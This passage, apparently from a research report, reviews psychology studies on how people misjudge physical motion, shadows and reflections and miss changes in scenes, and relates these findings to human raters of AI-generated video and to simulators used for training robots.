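Here x₀ and y₀ are the ball's position at the moment of the cut, vₓ and vᵧ are its horizontal and vertical speeds, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since the cut. The model also included some uncertainty, because a viewer can't tell exactly how far away the pendulum is meant to be, and so how fast the ball should fall on the screen. Small errors in following the ball's path also add up as it falls. Rival models used wrong rules, such as that the ball always drops straight down.

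The students' average choices correlated with the Newtonian model's at 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing. High correlations were easy to get because the landing places were spread widely, and even the landing places implied by the drawings correlated with the model's at 0.946. The students' errors are a better test of the model. When catching, students tended to put the bucket too close to the middle of the screen, and the model's choices were off in much the same way. The correlation between the students' errors and the model's was 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing. For the drawings it was −0.41, so the same sort of uncertainty can't explain the errors in the drawings.

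The Newtonian model also described 24 of the 32 students better than any rival model. One of the wrong rules fitted each of the other eight better, but none of them drew paths that followed that rule. Lack of practice can't explain the poor drawings either, because everyone drew after hundreds of attempts at catching and releasing.

The students had watched the pendulum swing before they caught or released the ball, but had drawn the path on a still diagram. To test whether this remaining difference mattered, Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 67 new students all drew the path with a mouse. About half first watched the pendulum swing to the point of the cut, and the rest saw only the final picture.

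Watching the swing changed some of the drawings. For a cut at the lowest point, 13 students who had seen only the picture drew the ball dropping straight down, compared with five who had watched it swing. But at the end of the swing, where a straight drop is correct, only 6% of those who had watched drew one, compared with 24% of the others. Many of them seem to have thought the ball was still moving sideways. At the other three points, the researchers found no difference in how many students drew the correct curve. Students got information about the ball's speed from watching it, which sometimes misled them, but there was no evidence that they learned better principles. With only about 33 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

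This result is compatible with the curved-tube experiment. The students who watched the pendulum still had to supply the rest of the motion themselves, while Kaiser and colleagues showed people the ball after it had left the tube. A rater, like the people in that study, is shown the motion and doesn't have to supply it.

### Why wheels are harder

Even seeing the whole motion doesn't always help. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, concluded that animation gives people accurate intuitions when only one dimension of information affects how the object moves. The advantage disappears when the motion depends on more than one dimension, or when the viewer can't see the movement properly.

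Proffitt and Gilden (1989), in *Understanding natural dynamics*, had already proposed a reason. They argued that people judging a motion can make effective use of only one noticeable kind of information, and do not combine several kinds into a new quantity. One kind is enough for a ball in flight, because only the position of its centre of mass over time matters. For a spinning or rolling object, the distribution of its mass and its orientation also matter.

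Suppose a hoop and a solid disc roll down the same ramp without slipping. Both lose height and gain speed, but some of the energy goes into turning instead of moving forward. All of the hoop's mass is at the rim, so turning takes a larger share of its energy than of the disc's, and the hoop rolls more slowly. The acceleration is

a = g sin θ / (1 + k)

where θ is the slope of the ramp and k depends on how the mass is distributed. For the disc k is ½, and for the hoop it is 1. The disc therefore accelerates at two-thirds of the rate of a block sliding without friction, and the hoop at half that rate. The hoop takes about 15% longer to reach the bottom, whatever the two objects weigh and however large they are.

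A viewer who follows only the position of each object has no reason to expect the disc to finish first. If a video generator showed the two finishing together, many raters would probably accept the clip, and some might object to a clip that correctly showed the disc ahead.

In five experiments, Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990, *Understanding wheel dynamics*) found that undergraduates made large errors about wheels, both when solving problems and when watching wheels move. Bicycle racers and high-school physics teachers had similar misunderstandings, so neither experience with wheels nor knowledge of physics seems to be enough to prevent them.

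Proffitt and Gilden's account explains why people can recognise the right path for an object leaving a tube but misjudge the motion of a wheel. It is harder to test than it appears, because they say that people also make errors when they mistake a simple motion for a complicated one, and this could explain almost any error with a simple motion after the fact. The account is more useful as a warning about rolling, spinning and toppling objects, where a rater's impression that the motion looks natural may be poor evidence that it is physically possible.

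### A thrown ball that speeds up

Hecht and Bertamini found a false belief about a much simpler motion, that of a thrown ball, and this belief also affects what people accept on a screen. Nothing pushes a ball forward after it leaves the thrower's hand. It slows as it rises and speeds up as it falls, while air resistance slows it a little throughout. But when 176 American undergraduates chose among descriptions of a throw, 47% chose one in which the ball kept speeding up after it left the hand.

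The researchers repeated the questionnaire twice in Britain. In a group of 48, mostly sports students, 40% made the error, and regular ball players did no better than the others. In a group of 84 psychology students, who answered before seeing any drawing of the throw, 61% made the error.

Hecht and Bertamini then used animations to test whether a ball that sped up would look wrong. Eleven people watched one stick figure throw a ball to another and rated how natural each throw looked. The ball always followed a curve of the same general shape, but its horizontal speed could change on the way. In one version, this speed rose by 80%, from 8.1 to 14.6 metres a second, after the ball had covered a fifth of its course. People rated this version as more natural than one with a constant horizontal speed when the ball was thrown at 10 degrees above the ground, but less natural when it was thrown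 at 45 degrees.

The comparison had a flaw. To keep the path the same at different speeds, the researchers had to change the strength of gravity. In the shallow throws it was between 1.4 and 5.6 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth. Even the throw that served as the correct one therefore had unrealistic gravity, and people may have been choosing between two odd motions.

A further experiment with nine people used a more realistic three-dimensional scene, normal gravity and a launch angle of 22.5 degrees. This time the correct throw had the highest average rating, and the ball that sped up just after its release came second. Two of the nine still gave their highest ratings to the ball that sped up. The false belief seems to weaken, but not disappear, when people see a realistic throw. But these groups are very small, and Hecht and Bertamini do not report whether the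 mistaken ratings came from the people who held the belief.

They suggest that people attribute the acceleration of the thrower's arm to the ball. This would explain why changes of speed near the thrower looked more natural than changes near the end of the flight. They accept that this is speculative.

People also have only a loose idea of what path a thrown ball should follow. When Hecht and Bertamini showed 96 students drawings of different paths, the students rated a parabola as highly natural, but they also gave high ratings to an arc of a circle and part of a sine wave. Because they accepted the correct path along with the wrong ones, they were tolerant of errors more than they were mistaken about the path.

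### Faulty theories or approximate simulation

McCloskey and colleagues attributed the classic errors to a false theory of motion that people hold. It resembles the medieval idea of impetus, in which setting an object in motion gives it an internal force that keeps it moving until the force wears off. On this view, the curved tube gives the ball a curved impetus that lasts for a while after the ball leaves the tube.

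The main alternative is that people run a mental simulation. They move a rough model of the scene forward step by step, much as video game software works out where objects go next. The simulation uses shortcuts and contains errors, but for familiar events it gives roughly Newtonian results.

Smith and colleagues think people use a simulation when they catch or release the ball, and verbal rules when they draw or explain. For example, someone might reason that the ball is moving to the right and gravity pulls it down, so it will go down and to the right. That is true, but many wrong paths also fit that description. A simulation takes more effort, and people may not think it worthwhile when nobody has asked for a precise answer. People might instead simulate the path well and draw it badly, but Smith and colleagues consider this less likely, because people give the same mistaken explanations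 when they haven't drawn anything first.

The two explanations make different predictions about a rater.

| Explanation | Watching a clip | Reading a claim about motion |
|---|---|---|
| False theory | Accepts wrong motion that fits the theory and flags correct motion that contradicts it | Makes the same errors |
| Approximate simulation | Notices large errors, but misses small ones and those that depend on something the simulation leaves out | Does well if the description is easy to simulate, but may otherwise rely on verbal rules and make the classic errors |

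If the false-theory explanation were right about clips, a rater who believed in curved impetus would accept the ball that curved after leaving the tube and flag the one that went straight. Youden's J would be negative on those clips, and a panel of people with the same belief would agree on the wrong answer. If raters instead relied on a noisy but unbiased mental simulation, they would make scattered errors, which a majority vote could reduce.

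For the curved tube, the evidence favours simulation, since people mostly go wrong when they can't see the motion. The wheel experiments also fit simulation if it leaves out how an object's mass is distributed, but then raters would share the error and voting would not help. Neither explanation easily accounts for the thrown ball. In an accurate simulation, the ball would not speed up after its release, and it would not under the impetus theory either, because impetus is supposed to wear off.

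Other findings also give reason to doubt that people hold one stable false theory. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, found that people's predictions and explanations changed with how the problem was displayed and what form of answer was required. They found little evidence that an impetus theory played a significant part. None of Smith and colleagues' 32 students drew the pendulum's path as the impetus theory predicts. People may sometimes put an answer together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

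The Open Encyclopedia entry, which draws on a 2025 review by Hartshorne and Jing, finds no strong consensus about how people reason about motion. It reports that the classic mistakes are "largely absent" when researchers use realistic moving scenes instead of sketches. But the study it cites for this claim is an earlier version of the pendulum work by Smith, Battaglia and Vul, and the experiments on wheels and thrown balls show that the claim is too broad if it covers every kind of motion.

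Critics of the simulation account also point to errors that a realistic simulation should not produce. One is a physical version of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Defenders reply that any simulation with limited time and memory has to take shortcuts, which can cause systematic errors. In several recent accounts, people switch between simulation and simple rules depending on the task.

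For a rater, the type of motion and the form of the question matter more than which explanation is correct. When people watch a clip of a ball leaving a tube, most are more likely to be right than their stated beliefs would suggest, but this may not be true for a rolling wheel. Someone who only reads about a motion, as a judge does when two AI systems debate a physics puzzle, doesn't get whatever help a clip would have given. Hecht and Bertamini's questionnaires come closest to testing that situation, because students had to choose among written statements about the ball's speed. About half chose a false statement, even though they had seen the event many times.

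## Small errors of motion, shadow and reflection that viewers accept

People who know how something should move will still accept a clip in which it moves slightly wrong. Hardly anyone objects if an animated ball leaves the thrower's hand 5% faster than the arm could have sent it, but most people object if it leaves 90% faster. The tolerance threshold, the size of error at which a viewer accepts the clip half the time, lies somewhere in between.

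Much of the evidence on these thresholds comes from computer graphics. Game developers may simulate physics inaccurately because calculating every collision exactly would take too long, or because a ball has to land in a particular place for the game to work. They want to know how large the inaccuracies can be before players notice.

### How to find a threshold

Researchers distort one quantity in a correct animation by a known amount and ask viewers whether the result looks natural. *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations* (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003) used a staircase procedure, which concentrates the trials around each viewer's threshold. One staircase starts with no error and increases it until the viewer objects, then reduces it until the viewer accepts the clip, then increases it again. Another starts with an obvious error and begins by reducing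 it. The computer mixes clips from several staircases so that viewers can't guess what comes next. Each staircase ends after eight reversals, and the average error at the last four is the estimate of the threshold.

To estimate how often viewers would accept errors of other sizes, O'Sullivan and colleagues assumed a bell-shaped curve. If T is the threshold, their formula simplifies to

p(x) = 2^(−(x/T)²)

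where p(x) is the probability that a viewer accepts an error of size x. An error half as large as the threshold would pass 84% of the time, and one twice as large only 6% of the time.

Only the 50% point comes from data, and the rest of the curve is an assumption. The formula also implies that viewers always accept a correct clip, though real viewers raise some false alarms. A threshold also doesn't separate a viewer's sensitivity to errors from their criterion for reporting them. A viewer who notices a small error but doesn't think it worth reporting can have the same threshold as one who never sees it.

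### Colliding balls

In O'Sullivan and colleagues' basic scene, a grey ball comes in from the right and strikes a stationary one at an angle. The researchers told viewers to imagine the balls in outer space, with equal masses and no gravity or friction. They distorted the directions in which the balls moved off, the balls' speeds or the timing of the collision. Each set of tests had 14 or 15 viewers.

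On average, viewers accepted a delay of about 60 milliseconds between contact and the struck ball's first movement, or three or four frames at 60 frames a second. They also accepted a small gap between the balls when they were meant to collide, and a much larger gap when the camera angle hid it. They were more willing to accept balls that moved off too fast than too slowly.

Viewers tolerated much larger errors in the path of the striking ball than in that of the struck ball. O'Sullivan and colleagues think people pay more attention to the struck ball, though they call this an assumption.

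O'Sullivan and colleagues modelled their experiment on an earlier one with flat discs. Kaiser and Proffitt reported that earlier experiment in *Observers' sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions* (1987), and concluded that people are competent at telling normal collisions from impossible ones, with or without friction. Their viewers' thresholds for errors of direction were about half those O'Sullivan and colleagues found, and the viewers did not tolerate a disc that started moving before anything touched it. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that their own viewers were more lenient because the solid-looking balls made directions harder to judge. The balls and the display were also larger. A threshold therefore describes viewers of a particular display and should not be applied directly to another.

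Viewers in the two experiments also preferred a wider angle between the struck object's path and the striking object's original direction, whether that sent the struck object up or down. In Kaiser and Proffitt's experiment, this bias was easy to mistake for an expectation of gravity, because the moving disc always struck from above and viewers were more tolerant when the struck disc went too far downwards than when it went too far upwards. O'Sullivan and colleagues also had the ball strike from below, and in those collisions viewers were more tolerant of a path that went too far upwards.

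Errors in spin were harder to notice than errors in straight-line speed, as Proffitt and Gilden's account of wheels would predict. But viewers who accepted a wrong spin may not always have been mistaken. If a block spins too fast after a ball hits it, the spin would be correct for a block of lighter material. The researchers had told viewers to assume equal density, but nothing in the picture ruled out a lighter block. When two balls move off at the wrong angles or speeds, however, no combination of masses would make the collision correct.

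### Jumps and throws

In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to recordings of people jumping. Viewers noticed errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration.

Errors in a jumper's horizontal speed are easier to notice than errors in vertical speed, perhaps because horizontal speed should stay almost constant in the air, so any change stands out. Vertical speed changes throughout the jump, so the viewer has to notice that it is changing by the wrong amount. Sudden gains in speed may be easier to notice than losses because a jumper in mid-air has nothing to push against, while people are used to seeing things slow down.

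In *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues recorded a man throwing a tennis ball to someone five metres away, once overarm and once underarm, and put his movements on a realistic animated character. They then changed the ball's release speed but not the arm movement. The ball still followed a correct curve under normal gravity, so viewers could find the error only by comparing the ball's motion with the arm's.

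Another experiment replaced the man with a wooden ramp that released the ball at the same speed and angle. Each experiment had 15 viewers. They knew that the ball might be too fast or too slow, and they could hold a real tennis ball while they judged. The table gives the average thresholds, with the middle of each accepted range in the last column.

| How the ball was launched | Largest decrease in speed accepted | Largest increase accepted | Middle of the range |
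|---|---|---|---|
| By a person, overarm | 26% | 48% | 11% too fast |
| By a person, underarm | 14% | 48% | 17% too fast |
| By a ramp, same launch as the overarm throw | 35% | 25% | 5% too slow |
| By a ramp, same launch as the underarm throw | 39% | 14% | 12% too slow |

An underarm throw that is 48% faster travels slightly more than twice as far. So half the time, viewers accepted a ball flying more than ten metres after an arm movement that had actually thrown it about five.

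These averages are only rough thresholds. For the overarm throw, acceptance fell gradually, from 75% to 25% as the added speed rose from about 36% to about 60%. Individual viewers' thresholds also varied, typically by about 20 percentage points either side of the average.

People can judge throws better than this in some conditions. Vicovaro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw only points of light on a thrower's body accurately estimated how far he had thrown an unseen sandbag. The bag weighed 2.5 kilograms, and throwing something that heavy takes visible effort from the whole body. A tennis ball weighs about 60 grams, and much of its speed can come from the wrist and fingers, which viewers of the animation could barely see.

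### Why tolerance is lopsided

Viewers' tolerance of extra and lost speed varied with the type of motion. They were more tolerant of extra speed in a ball after a collision or a human throw, and of lost speed in a jumper or a ball that came off a ramp.

In the throwing experiments, the accepted range was between 53 and 74 percentage points wide in all four cases. What changed most between the person and the ramp was where the range was centred. This suggests that viewers were about equally strict each time but compared the ball with a different idea of what was normal. If a viewer's idea of a normal throw is 17% too fast, a ball that is slightly too slow will seem further off than it is. (This assumes that viewers tolerate equal departures on either side of what they think is normal, which the experiments did not test.)

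Vicovaro and colleagues suggest that viewers' sense of a normal throw comes from their own experience. The recorded underarm throw left the hand at a steep angle of 51 degrees, and it is hard to throw a ball only a short way like that. This explanation is supported by a further test, in which the researchers changed the speed of the throwing arm to match the ball and the thresholds did not change significantly. Viewers seem to have judged mainly whether the ball travelled a reasonable distance for that kind of throw. When the ball left the hand at a steeper angle, they accepted much shorter throws.

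That explanation can't cover the ramp, because viewers have no first-hand experience of launching a ball that way. For the ramp, the researchers consider a tendency to expect gravity to be stronger than it is, which would make a slower ball and a shorter flight look right. They cite *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* (Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard, 2008), in which viewers tolerated increases in gravity better than decreases. Viewers in that study were also more sensitive to some errors when a human-like character made the movement, while Vicovaro and colleagues found no overall difference between the person and the ramp. But the character in the 2008 study flew through the air itself, whereas in Vicovaro and colleagues' study only the ball did.

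### A ball that gains energy

Evidence from bouncing balls suggests the opposite about gravity. In *The psychophysics of bouncing*, Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel (2023) showed 30 students a black disc that fell onto a surface and rebounded. The students said whether they saw a physical bounce, a living thing moving by its own internal force, or neither.

The main quantity the researchers varied was the coefficient of restitution, C, which is the speed just after the impact divided by the speed just before it. The height of the rebound depends on its square:

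h₁ / h₀ = C²

where h₀ is the height of the fall and h₁ the height of the rebound. A ball that gets no energy from elsewhere can't have a C above 1. At 1.25 it would rise to 1.56 times its starting height on the first bounce and 3.8 times on the third.

When the disc bounced three times, the students recognised the limit well. Their answers changed from mostly "physical bounce" to mostly "living thing" between C values of 0.875 and 1.125. The limit had much less effect when they saw only one bounce. In the slowest version with natural acceleration, most answers were "physical bounce" even at a C of 1.75, where the disc rises to three times the height it fell from. A single bounce violates the limit just as severely, but three bounces give the viewer several heights to compare.

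The "living thing" answers also matter for rating. A viewer who sees a ball gain height may notice something odd, then explain it by supposing that the ball is jumping. That is a sensible interpretation of a cartoon character, but if the clip shows an ordinary rubber ball, the viewer may not report a violation they noticed.

The students were also more likely to judge a bounce physical when gravity was weak. They answered "physical bounce" 26% of the time when the disc fell under full Earth gravity, 45% at a quarter of Earth gravity and 52% at a sixteenth. "Physical bounce" was not the majority answer for any version with full gravity.

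This preference may not have been a mistake. At a sixteenth of normal gravity, the disc took about half a second to fall 8.5 centimetres on the screen. A real ball takes just as long to fall 1.36 metres, so a student who took the disc for a larger ball seen from further away would have been right to find its motion natural. Vicovaro and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite other studies in which people underestimated how fast life-size objects fall. They also describe an earlier experiment on bouncing, in which viewers found decreases in gravity unnatural but hardly noticed increases. Together with the results of Reitsma and colleagues, these findings leave it unclear whether people expect gravity to be weaker or stronger than it is. The answer may depend on how well they can judge the size of the scene.

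Results for timing errors were more consistent. A pause of 60 milliseconds at the moment of impact did not spoil the impression of a bounce, and a pause of 30 milliseconds slightly improved it. Sixty milliseconds was also the average delay between two balls that viewers accepted in O'Sullivan and colleagues' study.

### What a shadow or reflection has to obey

A still picture can also be physically impossible if its lighting is wrong. Light travels in straight lines, so a lamp, the top of a post and the tip of the post's shadow must lie on one line. They also line up in a photograph, because perspective keeps straight lines straight. If a scene has a single small light, every line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object must pass through that light.

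A ruler makes it easy to check whether the shadows in a drawing are possible. Imagine a side view of a lamp and two posts in a row, with the lamp 12 centimetres above the ground and each post 6 centimetres tall. The left post is 4 centimetres from the point directly below the lamp, and the right post is 3 centimetres from it. A straight line from the lamp across the top of each post meets the ground where that post's shadow should end, which makes the left shadow 4 centimetres long and the right shadow 3 centimetres long. If the right shadow is drawn 5 centimetres long instead, a line from its end across the top of the post passes 2.4 centimetres below the lamp. The picture is then impossible if the lamp is the only light, although the longer shadow looks quite ordinary.

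When the lamp is outside the picture, the viewer needs at least three such lines, because any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere. The viewer also has to know there is only one light, since a second lamp could explain the longer shadow.

A similar rule applies to reflections. A flat mirror shows each point directly opposite its real position and equally far behind the glass, so the lines joining points to their reflections are parallel in the room. In a picture, these lines either stay parallel or meet at a single vanishing point. If they meet, a reflection whose line misses that point is in the wrong place.

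### How well people check shadows and reflections

Farid and Bravo (2010) showed people computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. People almost always identified the impossible scenes when the shadows ran in opposite directions, but they did little better than chance when the shadows came from two different lights on the same side of the room.

Later researchers ran seven online experiments with realistic city scenes. In four of them, people judged whether the shadow of one lamppost, or the reflection of one street sign, was consistent with the rest of the picture. Each person judged four scenes, half of them impossible, with no time limit. They were first shown on screen which object to judge. Each angle in the table is the average difference between the direction from the sign to its false reflection and the correct direction.

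| What people judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow (102 people) | 46% | 25% | 0.21 |
| Reflection, 1° out (79 people) | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reflection, 2.4° out (120 people) | 55% | 32% | 0.23 |
| Reflection, 3.5° out (97 people) | 75% | 28% | 0.47 |

The three reflection experiments suggest a threshold like those for motion, because people did better as the error grew. The vanishing point was also further from the centre of the picture in the 1° experiment, so the smaller error may not fully explain the worse performance there. The 2.4° and 3.5° experiments had the same vanishing points, so the larger error alone raised J from 0.23 to 0.47.

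The other three experiments let people correct the shadow themselves. When they could rotate it freely, they set about half of the shadows within 10 degrees of the right direction. Letting them change its size as well did not help. In the third, 114 people chose from 11 versions of each scene and picked the correct one 25% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. They came within one step of it 55% of the time. People seem to know only roughly where a shadow should fall.

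People spent an average of 17 to 57 seconds on each picture, so haste doesn't explain these results. They also knew which object to examine, whereas a rater looking at a whole scene would not. People who often played video games were better at spotting the impossible shadows, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and may not replicate.

Many people also have mistaken beliefs about mirrors. In a standard problem described in The Psychologist, a British magazine, you enter a room at one end and walk parallel to a long wall with a metre-wide mirror in the middle, and you have to say when you would first see yourself. You would see yourself when you reach the near edge of the mirror, because light from your face comes straight back to you only if you are directly opposite the glass. Many adults think they would see themselves before they reach that edge. Others expect their reflection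 to appear first at the far edge, a mistake made by between 20% and 40% of people in research by Bertamini, Spooner and Hecht (2003).

Croucher, Bertamini and Hecht (2002), in *Naive Optics*, found that students who made the first error knew the law of reflection when asked about a single ray of light, and that physics students did no better than psychology students. Ignorance of optics is therefore not the cause. As with the pendulum, people could know a rule and still not apply it when predicting what would happen. However, these were paper-and-pencil problems, and people use real mirrors every day without difficulty, so a false belief about where a reflection first appears does not prove that a false reflection in a video would look right.

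Vision scientists explain that wrong shadows and reflections look acceptable because the visual system seems to check light against only a few simple rules. A shadow has to be darker than the surface around it and must not look like a solid object, but its shape, colour and direction matter much less. Painters have relied on this for centuries, painting shadows that point the wrong way, glasses of water that don't bend the view behind them, and people looking at reflections they could not see from where they stand. Few viewers notice. Simple rules may even be useful, because ignoring most effects of light helps an animal recognise objects when the light changes.

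The explanation fits the small errors well, but the visual system must be at least somewhat sensitive to lighting direction, since Farid and Bravo's viewers almost always caught shadows that ran in opposite directions. In one experiment with cubes, people took about eight seconds on average to find the single cube lit from a different side and were wrong 30% of the time, but in another they found the odd cube quickly. Viewers can evidently judge lighting direction roughly, at least when asked to and when the display makes it easy.

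### Harmless in a film, harmful in a simulator

For a film or a game, the viewer's tolerance is a reasonable standard. If nobody minds that a lamppost's shadow is 15 degrees out, there is little reason to correct it. O'Sullivan and colleagues take a similar view, borrowing the idea of fitness for purpose from people who build simulators for aviation and military training. A simulation needs to be as realistic as its use requires, and for entertainment that often means it has to look right.

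A robot trained in a simulator, by contrast, will eventually have to act in the real world. Suppose it learns to throw from the altered underarm animation, which a viewer would accept half the time. In that animation, a certain swing of the arm sends the ball more than ten metres. If the robot makes the same swing to hit a real target ten metres away, the ball will land about halfway there.

An error's visibility is also a poor guide to the harm it does. A misplaced shadow makes no difference to a robot that works by touch, but it could mislead one that uses shadows to judge how high its gripper is above a table. Viewers can easily overlook a 60-millisecond delay at a collision, but a table-tennis ball moving at five metres a second travels 30 centimetres in that time.

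Some developers hope to use video generators as world models, systems that predict what will happen next and in which a robot could practise. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, measured how fast dropped balls fell in clips from several generators. Average gravity ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth. Speeding up all of a model's clips by the same factor still left large differences between them, so the clips were not simply in slow motion. The researchers conclude that a system in which objects fall as if on the Moon can't be a reliable world model.

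In one of these generators, with an average gravity of 1.81 m/s², a ball would take about 1.49 seconds to fall two metres, instead of 0.64. A viewer might take the clip for slow motion and see nothing wrong. A robot that had learned its timing from such clips, and did not use its camera to correct it, would close its hand 0.85 seconds too late. Thozhiyoor and colleagues raised the generator's average gravity to 6.43 m/s² by training it further on 100 correct clips. The fall would then take 0.79 seconds, which many viewers would probably accept, but the robot would still be 0.15 seconds late and miss the ball.

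## Violations missed because attention was elsewhere

In the experiments on thrown balls and lamppost shadows, viewers knew what they had to judge. But someone rating a generated clip usually has a whole scene to watch, so they may miss an impossible event and approve the clip. Almost anyone would call it impossible for a ball to drift through a table leg, but a rater may not notice it happening in the corner of a kitchen.

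An experimenter can't tell from the verdict alone whether a rater missed an event or saw it and thought it normal. The experimenter can check by playing the clip again, pointing to the right place and asking what happens there. A rater who now says that the ball goes through the table leg, and that this can't happen, had the right belief but missed the event. One who describes the motion correctly and still sees nothing wrong with it has a mistaken belief or a high tolerance for error. Some psychologists do a similar check by ending their experiments with a trial in which people only have to look for the thing they may have missed, to make sure that it was visible.

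Failing to see an event and misunderstanding the physics need different remedies. If a rater never saw the ball reach the table leg, teaching them that solid objects can't pass through each other won't help. They need to be shown where to look, which wouldn't help a rater who believes that thrown balls speed up.

### Changes hidden by an interruption

Change blindness, or missing a change that an interruption hides, is easy to produce with photographs. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated a photograph with an altered copy in which one thing had moved, changed colour or disappeared. A blank grey screen appeared between the pictures for 80 milliseconds, and the scene changed every 640 milliseconds. The pictures alternated for up to a minute, until the viewer pressed a key and said what was changing. Each experiment had ten viewers, who knew what types of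 change to expect and had practised on six examples.

Five other people had described each scene. When the change affected something that none of the five had mentioned, viewers needed an average of 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds) to find it, and more than 80 alternations for some pictures. Changes to things that at least three of the five had mentioned took an average of 7.3 alternations to find, although these changes covered a smaller area on average. Without the blank screens, viewers needed only 1.4 alternations (0.9 seconds), and it made no significant difference which part of the scene changed.

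Viewers also found the changes much faster if they first read a word or two naming the thing that would change. The words did not make the object easier to see, so the difficulty must have been knowing where to attend. Normally a sudden change creates a flicker of movement in one place, which draws attention there. The blank screen makes the whole picture flicker, so the viewer has to compare the scene with memory item by item.

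An interruption can make a change hard to find without covering it. *Change blindness* (Simons and Levin, 1997) describes an experiment in which patches of dots flashed elsewhere in the picture as the change happened, like mud hitting a windscreen. Viewers still needed time and effort to find the change, though less than when the interruption was a blank screen.

Cuts in films have the same effect. Film crews shoot scenes out of order, so details often differ from one shot to the next. In *Ace Ventura: When Nature Calls*, the pieces on a chess board disappear between two shots. According to Simons and Levin, almost every film contains such mistakes, and audiences usually miss them.

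In *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, Levin and Simons (1997) tested whether people would miss a change to the thing they were watching. They made short films of a single actor doing something like getting up from a chair or answering a telephone, and replaced the actor with a different person during a cut. Two-thirds of the 40 viewers failed to notice. *Current Approaches to Change Blindness* (Simons, 2000) describes another film, in which the camera panned briefly away from a table and a box had replaced a soda bottle when it panned back. None of the viewers noticed, even though the bottle was the main object in the film.

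The effect also occurs in person. Simons and Levin had an experimenter stop pedestrians on a university campus and ask for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carried a door between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind it. The two experimenters differed in height, clothing and voice, but only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change, all of them students of about the experimenters' age. Simons and Levin suspected that the older pedestrians had registered only "some student", so the experimenters dressed as construction workers and repeated the experiment with 12 students, of whom only four noticed.

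These groups are small, but Simons and Levin conclude from many experiments of different designs that people remember the gist of a scene from one view to the next and assume the details are the same.

All of these changes were physically possible, since the second experimenter really stepped out from behind the door. The experiments measure whether people notice a change, which a rater has to do before judging whether it could happen.

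Suppose a bus in a generated clip drives past three lampposts, and only two are there when it has gone. If the third lamppost had vanished in full view, the sudden change would have drawn the viewer's attention. The bus hides that change, so the viewer can notice only by remembering that there were three lampposts. Much the same happens if the camera swings away from the lampposts and back, because everything on the screen moves at once. This may partly explain why people made more errors in IntPhys when a screen hid the change.

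The clip is harder than the flickering photographs in that the lamppost vanishes only once, while the photographs repeated the same change dozens of times. But it is easier in that the bus never hides the whole scene and a rater may be able to replay the clip.

### Changes to shadows

People accept shadows that point the wrong way, and they may also miss changes to shadows. Ehinger and colleagues (2016) tested this with alternating photographs in which either an object or a cast shadow changed. *Visual attention in change blindness for objects and shadows* (Hermens and Zdravković, 2022) reports that viewers in that study detected changes to objects more accurately than most changes to shadows. Whether the object casting the shadow was in the picture made no difference.

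But those viewers had some reason to concentrate on objects. The example in their instructions seems to have been a change to an object, and so were many of the extra trials. Only about 60% of the viewers said afterwards that they had noticed any shadows changing, and these viewers showed a smaller advantage for objects.

Hermens and Zdravković used the same photographs with 42 students and told them to expect equal numbers of object and shadow changes. The students first looked at each original photograph for 2.5 seconds. They then saw some of the originals again, each beside its altered copy, and had up to 15 seconds to find the difference. This time they found more of the shadow changes than the object changes. The new instructions may not fully explain this, because the earlier study alternated the pictures instead of showing them side by side. The students also tended to search the lower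 half of the pictures, where there were more shadows.

The students did badly overall. Individuals found about 10% to 50% of the changes, even though they knew that every pair contained one and had both versions in front of them.

### Missing what is in plain view

People can also miss an unexpected, plainly visible thing while attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white and one in black, each passing a basketball. The viewers had to count one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman in a gorilla costume or a woman with an open umbrella walked through the players and was in view for five seconds.

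Overall, 46% of viewers missed the woman. Some of the videos were made by overlaying transparent layers, as in older experiments of this kind, but even when the researchers filmed everyone together in the ordinary way, a third of viewers missed her. Viewers given the harder task of keeping separate counts of bounced and aerial passes missed her more often (55%) than those who only counted passes (36%).

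People were also more likely to notice the gorilla, which was black, if they were following the black team (58%) rather than the white team (27%). In an extra test, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and half of the 12 viewers still missed it.

In an older experiment by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, only 6 of 28 people who were following one team's passes reported a woman with an umbrella. People who watched the same film with no task always noticed her, which shows that visibility was not the problem. To test whether viewers saw her but forgot at once, other researchers stopped the film while she was still halfway across the court and questioned viewers immediately. Only 7% reported her, which makes forgetting an unlikely explanation.

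Checking whether a clip matches its description is much like counting passes. If the description is of a woman in a red coat feeding pigeons, the rater looks at the woman, the coat and the pigeons. A bench behind her could slowly sink into the pavement without the rater noticing.

Experts also have this problem. Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules (small abnormal growths) and put a picture of a gorilla in the last set. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and that the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

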